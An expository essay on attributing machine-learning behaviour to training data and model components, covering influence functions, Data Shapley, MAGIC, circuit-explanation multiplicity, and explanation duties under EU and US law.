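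Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which is its prediction for everything, and its loss on an example with value x is ½(θ − x)². Training on the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 sets θ to their average, 4. For the last example, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, so the estimated shift from removing it is −6/5, which takes θ to 2.8. Retraining without that example gives 2.5, so the estimated shift is 20% too small. With 100 examples, it would be only 1% too small. Large networks have far too many weights to calculate H⁻¹ exactly, so practical methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK use approximations.

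**Datamodels**, which Andrew Ilyas and others introduced in 2022, rely on real training runs. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record how each one behaves. They fit a formula that predicts the behaviour by adding up a weight for each example present. For the earlier outcomes of 0, 20, 10 and 60, with all four subsets equally common, the best fit is a constant of −7.5 plus 35 for A and 25 for B. This predicts 52.5 for A and B together instead of 60, because a sum of separate weights can't reproduce an interaction.

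**Data Shapley** applies the Shapley formula to training data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat each example or data source as a player and define v(S) as the performance of a model trained on S. To estimate the values, they put the examples in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the improvement. They stop early in each order once further examples make little difference. They repeat this for many orders and average each example's improvements.

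| Method | Number it gives each example | Type of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Effect of removing it from the full dataset | Removal effect |
| Influence function | Estimate of that effect from the finished model | Estimated removal effect |
| Datamodel | Average effect of including it in a random subset | Averaged removal effect |
| Data Shapley | Average effect over all orders of adding examples | Share of the total |

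*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) attributes Data Shapley's popularity partly to its being the only value that satisfies a set of axioms. Ghorbani and Zou list only three conditions (dummy, symmetry and additivity) and state that these determine the values up to an arbitrary constant. This isn't quite right, because the Banzhaf index also meets all three. Data Shapley is unique only if the values must also add up to the total, so the uniqueness argument applies only when the goal is to divide a total.

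The scores can still be useful. Ghorbani and Zou found that mislabelled examples were among those with the lowest scores. They also predicted cancer diagnoses using records from UK Biobank, a large medical database. Removing the patients with the lowest scores improved the predictions, and removing those with the highest scores made them worse. But these tests use only the ranking, so a rule that divided the credit very differently would also pass them if it ranked the patients in the same order.

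### Ten copies of the same example

Web data contains many duplicates. Suppose a model scores 60 on a behaviour if its training data includes at least one copy of a certain document, and 0 otherwise.

| Copies in the data | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing all | Data Shapley, per copy | Datamodel weight, per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
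| 3 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 6 | 0.1 |

As with redundant components in a circuit, testing the copies one at a time suggests that none of them matters. Data Shapley divides the 60 equally among them because a copy gets credit only in the orders where it comes before the others. The last column assumes that each random subset includes each document with probability ½. A copy then makes a difference only if the other nine are missing, which is rare. If the subsets kept a tenth of the data instead, each copy's weight would be about 23. Both weights correctly describe an average effect, but the ten weights add up to about 1 in the first case and 232 in the second, while removing all ten copies lowers the score by 60.

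*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also found, in tests on language models, that attribution methods perform worse when the training data contains redundancy.

Shares also depend on who makes the copies. Suppose two owners, P and Q, each supply the same document, and P then uploads more copies of it:

| Copies from P | P's Shapley total | Q's Shapley value | P's Banzhaf total | Q's Banzhaf value |
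|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 54 | 6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The model is the same in every row. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example in the first two rows, for sellers of identical data features, and concludes that Shapley's idea of fairness is inadequate for goods that people can copy freely. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves more generally that when data sources overlap, so that each adds less when more are already present, a player raises its total Shapley payoff with every redundant copy it makes. The Banzhaf index and leave-one-out remove this incentive, but their values no longer add up to 60. They also don't protect Q, whose Banzhaf value halves each time P adds a copy.

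Treating each owner as a single player would give P and Q 30 each, however many copies they upload. But P could get around this by registering under two names. The split would still depend on who counts as a player, just as the split of the mathematician's travel bill depended on whether the parties were three sponsors or six lectures.

### Training is random

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. So if a model retrained without an example behaves differently, the cause may be this randomness and not the missing example. Switching off a component of a finished model avoids this problem, because it gives the same result every time.

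*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the whole range of results that training might produce with and without an example. Suppose a model scores 40 in half of all training runs and 60 in the other half, but without a certain example it scores 0 in half and 100 in the other half. The average is 50 in both cases, so a method that compares only averages would give the example no influence. The paper reports a milder case from fitting a curve to a small artificial dataset. Removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

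They also dispute earlier findings that influence functions fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining, arguing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, and leaving out one example lowers the average by 0.1. For that difference to be twice its standard error, researchers would need about 80,000 runs with the example and as many without it. The effect is real and measurable in principle, but a single retrained model gives almost no evidence of it.

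*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the problem by studying one particular model. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so any change in the result comes from the examples removed. People often want to know this about a model that already exists. The answer may not apply to the next model trained on the same data, though averaging over many runs, each with its own fixed starting weights and data order, would give the effect for training in general.

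The order of the data also matters. The Shapley formula averages over hypothetical orders, but a real training run follows just one. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on either web text or computer code, without any arithmetic, and then gave both the same amount of arithmetic training. The model that began with code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the one that began with web text solved 26. The effect of the arithmetic examples therefore depended on what the model had learned before.

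### Influence functions may answer another question

Bae and colleagues compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining and traced the gap between them to five sources:

- **Starting point:** influence functions describe small changes to the finished model, whereas retraining usually starts again from random weights.
- **Damping:** to make H invertible, analysts add a term that keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
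- **Unfinished training:** developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining can also change the model simply by training it for longer.
- **Linearisation:** the formula assumes that removing an example has the same effect per unit of weight as slightly reducing it.
- **Solver error:** the calculation with H⁻¹ is only approximate.

The first three caused most of the gap in every task Bae and colleagues tested. They don't regard these three as errors. They found that influence functions instead closely match how the model would change if it stopped fitting the example but kept its other predictions as close as possible to what they were. For most networks, the remaining error was at least ten times smaller.

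This is a good defence of the method, but it limits what people can conclude from using the method. An answer to the second question may be enough for an engineer looking for mislabelled examples. But the claim that a model would never have learned a behaviour without a certain document is a claim about retraining, and an influence score is weak evidence for that.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that methods can disagree even without any approximation. They used a simple classifier of clothing images for which they could calculate the effects exactly, and varied one choice at a time: which behaviour to measure, how to change a training example's weight, and how to train the altered model. Each choice could change which examples ranked highest. For instance, rankings based on a single training step had almost no correlation with rankings based on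 fully re-optimising the model. Both rankings can be right, as with the two analysts, one of whom replaced a word with a blank and the other with a synonym.

### How well do the best methods predict retraining?

The usual test of a data attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, predict the change in the model's loss each time, and retrain to measure the actual change. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

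Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the influence of every example exactly by working backwards through each step of the training run. It avoids most of the gaps that Bae and colleagues described because it differentiates the actual training process. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, tested it again in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), with 300 retrained models in each setting. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to models that learned arithmetic from scratch.

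| Test of MAGIC | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, an image classifier | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, a language model, during fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters | 0.91 |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | Language model with 92 million parameters, during fine-tuning | 0.995 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model with 86 million parameters, full training run | 0.17–0.22 |
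| Lee and colleagues | Language model with 152 million parameters, 100 training steps at a time | 0.86–0.99 |

The first four tests removed a random 1% of the data. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, the best earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and no better than chance on Gemma-2B. The high scores for language models all come from fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after most of its training, or from short stretches of training. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in Lee and colleagues' calculation grew until 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting this growth kept the scores finite, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining.

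Explaining one prediction with MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further prediction takes as much again. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues found a way to share computation between predictions. With a tenth of the calculations normally needed for 500 predictions, their method scored 0.34 on the image classifier and 0.39 on the language model. With a fifth, it scored 0.45 and 0.55.

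A high score doesn't solve the problem of duplicates either. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members, and its accuracy falls as the group grows. On the image classifier, the score dropped from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen, Golubovic and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. If a document appears ten times, a random 1% of the data will almost never include all ten copies, so a method could score close to 1 and still fail to show that the document matters.

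Even accurate predictions can apply to only one training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different random starting points, batch sizes or training algorithms. The rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 across runs, so a block that mattered a lot in one run was little or no more likely than other blocks to matter in a different run.

Whole categories of data gave steadier results. When Lee and colleagues removed one type of arithmetic example and retrained, with three random seeds for each type, the average number of test problems solved out of 200 was:

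| Data removed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Arithmetic written as code | 139 |
| Arithmetic described in words | 143.7 |

This is strong evidence that these models needed the worked examples. It doesn't show that the models learned arithmetic from those examples alone, since the examples had the same format as the test, and a model might fail because it had never seen that format.

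### Do influential examples contain what the model learned?

People who look up the most influential training examples usually expect them to resemble the behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* with models similar to GPT-2. They trained one model on the full data and a second after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property. They then took the test questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as influential.

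For grammar, the results depended on the rule. One rule concerns words like "anymore", which need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). Removing sentences with such words from the training data cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%, so the model had learned the rule from them. Yet they made up at most 51% of the ten sentences ranked most influential. The maximum was 86% for sentences starting with "there are" and only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although an ordinary keyword search found the reflexives every time.

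Some of the other influential sentences were less directly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct, so a method that finds such a sentence hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. In the model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts covered by the training data fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Removing "Warsaw" even helped with some other questions, because the model no longer chose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Among the facts that depended on the removed sentences, about two-thirds of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one half. The model may have learned many facts from no particular sentence.

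### Paying owners by share

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes that developers be allowed to train on copyrighted work if they share the revenue with its owners in proportion to the owners' Shapley values. Thomas's objection has less force here, because he accepted that an agreed split can be useful even if it measures nothing, and a royalty may need only an agreed split. Owners and developers could settle on a worth function and a formula in advance, and an auditor could check that the developer had applied them correctly.

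People still have to accept the convention, and they might not for several reasons. One is the amount of computation it requires. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shapley values require developers to retrain the model on many combinations of data. With 22 data owners there are over four million combinations, so any practical scheme would have to use estimates.

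Owners could also game the formula by submitting copies. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) demonstrated this with two parties who pooled pictures of handwritten digits. As one party added copies of its data, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. The paper's remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes the worth function so that copying has no effect, but the parties then have to negotiate over the worth function too.

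An owner's payment would also depend on what other people contribute. A second collection of fiction may add little to a model that has already trained on one, so a novelist's share could fall when another novelist joins. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls dependence on a fixed dataset a fundamental limitation of Data Shapley. It studies a variant that averages an example's value over many datasets that might have been collected. This makes payments steadier, but someone has to decide which datasets to average over.

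Errors in the estimates matter as well, particularly to musicians who depend on a regular income. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, model a contract that combines a fixed fee with a royalty based on an attribution score. They measure how informative the score is by the slope of true contribution on measured contribution:

informativeness = Cov(measured, true) / Var(measured)

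If a score 10 points higher goes with a true contribution only 2 points higher on average, the score's informativeness is 0.2. The recommended royalty rate is this number divided by the musician's aversion to risk, kept between 0 and 1. A platform that cared only about profit would pay a fixed fee, so the recommendation assumes that someone also wants payments to reflect contributions.

One study tested two attribution methods on a music generator trained on 22 catalogues. It measured each catalogue's true contribution by the effect of leaving it out of the training data. The two methods could rank musicians similarly and still give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. For some catalogues, higher scores went with lower contributions. Because the estimates were so noisy, a fixed fee was better for nearly everyone than a royalty based on them. A royalty set by formula may therefore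 be acceptable in principle but not yet worth adopting.

Some owners may reject contribution as the basis for payment. Under one criterion in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, any use of a creator's work earns credit, even if training on it did not improve the model. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, warns that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

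The rule for dividing AI revenue can change how much each creator earns without changing the total. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a market with one high-quality and one low-quality creator. If they split the AI revenue equally, the high-quality creator earns less per unit of quality. Paying them in proportion to quality prevents this, but prices, the platform's profit and the creators' combined earnings are the same under both rules.

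## Would two auditors reach the same explanation?

An auditor can check that a company followed its depreciation method without settling Thomas's dispute or showing that the method is the true one. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for a machine, expects it to last three years and be worthless afterwards, and declares that it charges the same amount each year. The auditor can look at the invoice, ask whether three years is a reasonable estimate, and check that the first year's charge is $333. A charge of $500 would be a mistake. But if the company had declared a method that charges half the cost in the first year, a third in the second and a sixth in the third, the correct charge for the first year would be $500.

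In the volume edited by Young, Biddle and Steinberg observe that accountants put great weight on objective and verifiable data because they can be legally liable for the accuracy of financial statements. Companies can apply looser standards to allocations they use only internally.

The equivalent for a model is a declared attribution method. In the example where A alone produces 20, B alone 10 and both together 60, a developer that declares the Shapley value has to report 35 for A, so an auditor can reject a report of 40. For a real model, the declaration must also cover the model version, the output to explain, the baseline, the software and any random sampling. A second auditor who follows it should then get the same result, apart from small sampling errors.

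That check does not show whether another competent analyst, using a different but equally reasonable method, would have explained the model the same way.

### 15,840 ways to explain one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often such analysts would disagree about a circuit, using GPT-2 small and the name task, in which the model has to choose the right one of two names. Mahale identified seven choices an analyst makes when searching for a circuit, and took every option from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statement gave the circuit's dominant layers (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

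Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold for inclusion. The other 7,561 produced a statement.

Two of those combinations picked at random give different statements 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, the highest possible figure is about 89%. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it came from a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

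Making everyone agree on one of the seven choices would not help much:

| Choice | Options that ran | Pairs that still differ if all analysts choose the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search method | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random selection of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

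The choice of metric has the most effect on the statements companies file, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in circuit size. The combination of ablation and corrupted prompt explained 79%. A standards body that looked only at circuit size would therefore standardise the ablation and corrupted prompt, which have little effect on the statements.

### How much of the disagreement is about size?

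Analysts' settings indirectly determine the size of a circuit, which can range from 10 to 10,000 connections. Mahale therefore compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement. Even then, 27.1% of pairs differed in which layers dominated.

The circuits were not just noise. With size held fixed, 27.5% of pairs gave different full statements, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. Without that control, the comparison points the other way (73.2% against 67.7%), which Mahale attributes to the mix of sizes. The averages also hide large differences between sizes:

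| Connections in the circuit | Pairs that differ, discovered circuits | Pairs that differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the network, so it always leads to the same statement. The perfect agreement among the largest discovered circuits is therefore weak evidence that analysts found the same thing. At least a third of the pairs of discovered circuits disagreed at every size up to 2,000 connections.

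Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can implement the same mechanism, so the analysts might have been describing one mechanism differently. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They matched on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

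Some of these circuits were poor explanations, and a regulator could reasonably refuse to consider them. A third had only ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes got about 51% of prompts right, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%, so weak circuits can't fully explain the low agreement.

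The exact figures also call for caution because combinations failed to produce a circuit far more often under some metrics than others. Only 0.3% failed under comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit, while 78% failed under sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works by itself. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the statements instead of the intended quarter. Because the two metrics measure different things, analysts who use different ones can disagree without either being wrong. But the choice of metric doesn't explain all the disagreement, since 59.4% of pairs that used the same metric still differed.

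This is good evidence that circuit statements can depend heavily on an analyst's settings, but it comes from one small model and one task. Mahale planned to replicate the result on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. Larger models have more components, and it is unclear whether this would make analysts agree more or less.

### A test for filing an explanation

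Mahale proposes that a company should be allowed to file a statement about a circuit only if enough reasonable analyses support it:

1. List the choices an analyst has to make and the options for each, with a citation to show that each option is defensible.
2. Publish a fixed program that turns any circuit into a statement.
3. Run the combinations and calculate the share that produces the most common statement.
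4. Accept the evidence if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated level of disagreement.
5. Report the share, how often pairs of analyses disagree, and how many combinations failed.

For example, if six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late layers, the share is 60%, and 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree. Mahale set the pass mark at 95%, 90% or 80%. The GPT-2 statements reached 41.1%, so they failed at every level. Even the vaguest version, a choice between two statements for people affected by a decision, reached only 72.9%.

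The test spares a regulator from having to decide which settings are correct. But the company draws up the list of options, and it could raise the share of analyses that support its preferred statement by leaving out unfavourable options or including many similar favourable ones. It could also make the statement so vague that every analysis supports it. As written, the test requires only that some statement reaches the pass mark, so it needs a further rule that the company must file that statement.

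A high share would not make the statement true either. In the watermark experiment, all five attribution methods highlighted the mark even in networks that had not learned to rely on it.

Mahale starts from the principle that an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion. Accounting meets a weaker standard, under which two auditors should agree on whether a company followed its declared depreciation method but needn't agree that it was the best method. Each of Mahale's 7,561 statements could meet that standard, because anyone who runs the same code with the same settings should get the same circuit. Mahale's stricter principle is still reasonable for a statement such as "the early layers produce this behaviour", because people will read it as a discovery about the network, whereas readers of accounts can look up the depreciation method.

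### What the law requires companies to explain

Whether such disagreement matters legally depends on what companies must disclose. *Annex IV* of the European Union's AI Act lists the technical documentation required for high-risk AI systems. Companies must describe a system's "general logic", what its designers optimised it for, and how relevant its parameters are. They must also document measures that help the organisation using the system to interpret its outputs. The annex does not mention circuits or layers, so a company could comply without filing the kind of statement that Mahale studied.

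The European Union's *Article 86* gives people the right to ask for an explanation of "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision" for certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The two provisions have different timetables. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those classified through product safety law. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) describes the first group as stand-alone systems and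 the second as systems embedded in products.

Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the amendment postponed, so it is unclear how much anyone can rely on the article before December 2027.

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

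The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

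The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The reasons must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (Regulation B, quoted in Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular*). In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms, including AI, if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In another circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick reasons from the official sample form if these don't match the actual ones, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023).

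The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The circular only interpreted existing law, so withdrawing it did not by itself remove the duty to give reasons.

### Do these duties call for shares?

None of these provisions requires a company to divide a total among its causes:

| Duty | What the company must explain | What could satisfy it |
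|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | General logic and relevance of parameters | A description, with a ranking or removal effects |
| Article 86 | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | The effect of the system's output on the decision, and a list of the main factors |
| EU data protection law | Procedure and principles actually applied | A plain description, possibly with removal effects |
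| US credit law | Specific principal reasons | A ranking, or at least a way to separate the main reasons from the rest |

Suppose an applicant scores 40 and needs 60 for a loan. With a higher income she would score 55, with a longer credit history 50, and with both 80. Raising her income adds more than lengthening her credit history, whether the change comes first (15 points against 10) or second (30 against 25), so the lender can name income as the main reason and credit history as another. It can also tell her that neither improvement would be enough alone but both together would. The lender can say all this without deciding how many of the 40 points between her score and 80 are due to income.

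The ranking of reasons isn't always clear. If income matters more by itself but credit history matters more once other factors have improved, the principal reason depends on how the lender weights the two comparisons. A lender legally required to name its principal reasons then has some choice, and an auditor would need to know how it chose. The lender could avoid much of the difficulty by naming both.

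### When the company and the auditor have opposed interests

That choice matters more when the company doesn't want its decision challenged. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that engineers debugging their own model all want the most useful explanation. But when a bank refuses a loan and the customer suspects discrimination, the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

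Bordt and colleagues argue that complicated models generally have no unique true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among plausible ones without saying anything false. It can influence the explanation through its choice of method, the method's settings, the model itself and the reference data. Their experiments with standard datasets show how much room this leaves:

- On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different explanations for each person of the form "you would have got the loan if these details had been different".
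- Two types of model made the same prediction for 94% of cases in a diabetes dataset, but their SHAP scores could differ substantially even where the predictions agreed.
- In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everybody shifted almost all the credit from one feature to another.

Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner who wants to test the explanations has to run the model on cases of her choice, even for a basic check such as whether an explanation matches the model's decisions. Once she can do that, she can look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing the model's decisions for men and women on data she has selected. If she also sees the source code and training data, she can confirm that the company applied its explanation method properly, but she still can't establish that it was the correct method.

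This is a strong argument against relying on a company's own explanation in a dispute, but a weaker one for abandoning explanations altogether. A customer usually can't run the bank's model, so an explanation may give her the first hint of what to challenge. Bordt and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know everything an examiner could establish just by running a model. They conclude that if society is unwilling to leave companies any such discretion, it should forbid black-box models for this purpose and require simpler ones that people can inspect.

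If a company must declare one method before it knows who will complain, it cannot pick the most convenient explanation for each customer, though it can still pick a method that usually suits it.

Another approach is to make dishonesty unprofitable. Norman (2022), in *Strategyproof Explainable AI*, considers a regulator who taxes firms for harm caused by their algorithms, such as higher prices for consumers. The regulator uses the Shapley value to divide the cost of the harm among the algorithms' features, then charges the firms that use them. If adding features never increases the shares of the existing ones, no firm or group of firms can gain by misreporting what a feature is worth to them.

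The result depends on the strong assumptions that the regulator already knows how much harm every combination of features causes and that an extra feature never reduces the harm. In a real dispute, the company could often hide what the algorithm does. The proposal also uses shares to set incentives, so its success would not show that each feature caused the harm it was charged for.

Such schemes involve trade-offs. In Young's volume, Theodore Groves examines a shared service, such as a company's computing facilities, when headquarters doesn't know how much each division values it. He proves that no method can divide the full cost exactly, lead the divisions to report their true demand and also provide the best level of service. Norman's scheme involves this kind of trade-off too. Among schemes with the required property, the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss of efficiency, but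 some efficiency can still be lost.

### Should everyone use one standard method?

Accounting standards limit which methods companies may use. An AI standard could do the same by prescribing one way to calculate feature credits, including the baseline and reference data. For example, two lenders with identical models might report different credits for income, one giving it 35 points because it uses the Shapley value and the other giving it 50 because it always adds income last. A reader might think that income matters more to the second lender, and a common method would prevent this mistake.

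The same method can also make different models look alike, because models with equal Shapley values can have very different removal effects. The standard makes the reported numbers comparable, but people could still be wrong about how the models behave.

Mahale's results suggest that a standard for circuits would have to fix nearly every choice to be effective. If it fixed all seven, everyone who followed it would produce the same statement, and the filing test would give a perfect score. They would agree because the standard prescribed their settings, which is no evidence that those settings were good. Somebody would still have to try the settings the standard excludes to find out how sensitive the statement is.

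A published standard also gives companies a fixed measure to optimize for. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rise without any change in a model's predictions or explanations. And once companies have built their systems around a method, it may be hard to replace with a better one.

European law leaves room for either approach. Annex IV requires companies to list the official standards they have applied or, if they have applied none, to describe in detail how they met the requirements. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the European Commission to request further standards without undue delay. According to its preamble, the late preparation of standards has made compliance harder than expected.

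A standard for lenders would be more informative if it required experiments instead of shares of credit. It could require the lender to change the entry for sex on a set of applications and report how many decisions change, then compare refusal rates for men and women among real applicants. People would still have to agree on which applications to use and how large a difference is acceptable. But two auditors who ran the same tests should get the same results, and they could catch a lender that falsely reported no effect. Keeping some test cases secret would make it harder for the lender to prepare its model for them.

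## Can credit shares settle who or what is to blame?

Suppose an auditor tests a lender's system and finds that it wrongly refused 60 applicants. The lender had combined a scoring model from an outside vendor (A) with a new source of data about applicants (B). A alone would have led to 20 wrongful refusals, B alone to 10, and neither to none. These are the same outcomes as in the earlier example, so the Shapley value gives A 35 and B 25. But the auditor could also find out any of the following:

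- The vendor had warned the lender in writing not to use the model with that kind of data.
- The vendor knew about the problem and hid it from the lender.
- No reasonable test would have revealed the problem to either of them.

Most people would mainly blame the lender in the first case, the vendor in the second and perhaps nobody in the third. But the shares are 35 and 25 in all three cases, because the outcomes don't change. Blame also depends on what people had a duty to do, what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently. It can fall on somebody who isn't one of the factors, such as a manager who ignored a tester's warning.

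### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit criticised what he called the share-of-the-total view, which holds that when people produce something together, each of them is responsible for a share of it. On this view, if four people stand on a platform and their weight raises a lift that saves 100 trapped miners, each has saved 25.

Parfit asks what you should do if you are one of the four but could save other people by yourself somewhere else. In one version, a fifth person will take your place if you leave. In another, nobody can, and the miners will die if you go.

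| | Your share if you stay | People you could save elsewhere | Total saved if you stay | Total saved if you leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth person can replace you | 25 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Nobody can replace you | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Anyone who decides by comparing 25 with the number in the next column chooses wrongly in both versions. They stay when they aren't needed, and leave when 100 lives depend on them. Counting the fifth person as a participant would lower the Shapley share in the first version to 20, but that is still more than 10, so they would still stay.

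These examples bear on blame even though they concern a decision about the future, because people often blame somebody for having made the wrong choice. If we judged by shares, we would have to praise a rescuer who left 100 miners to die in order to save 50 other people.

Removal effects can't settle blame by themselves either. In another of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, yet both acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To apply this, we need to know what would have happened if neither had fired, but we don't need to assign each person a share of the death.

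### Degrees of responsibility that don't add up to one

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that can handle such cases. They find the smallest number, k, of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the act. The act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the act is not a cause.

Their main example is an election that somebody wins 11–0. Changing one vote would not change the winner. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In an election that really ended 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

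The Shapley value gives different numbers. Here the votes for the winner are the factors, and the outcome is 1 if they form a majority of all the votes cast and 0 if they don't:

| Result | Degree of responsibility of each winning voter | Sum of the degrees | Shapley share of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |

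The degrees measure how close each vote came to being decisive. They are not portions of a whole, so they need not add up to 1. Anyone can check the 1/6 by counting votes. The 1/11 follows from requiring eleven identical votes to share a total of 1.

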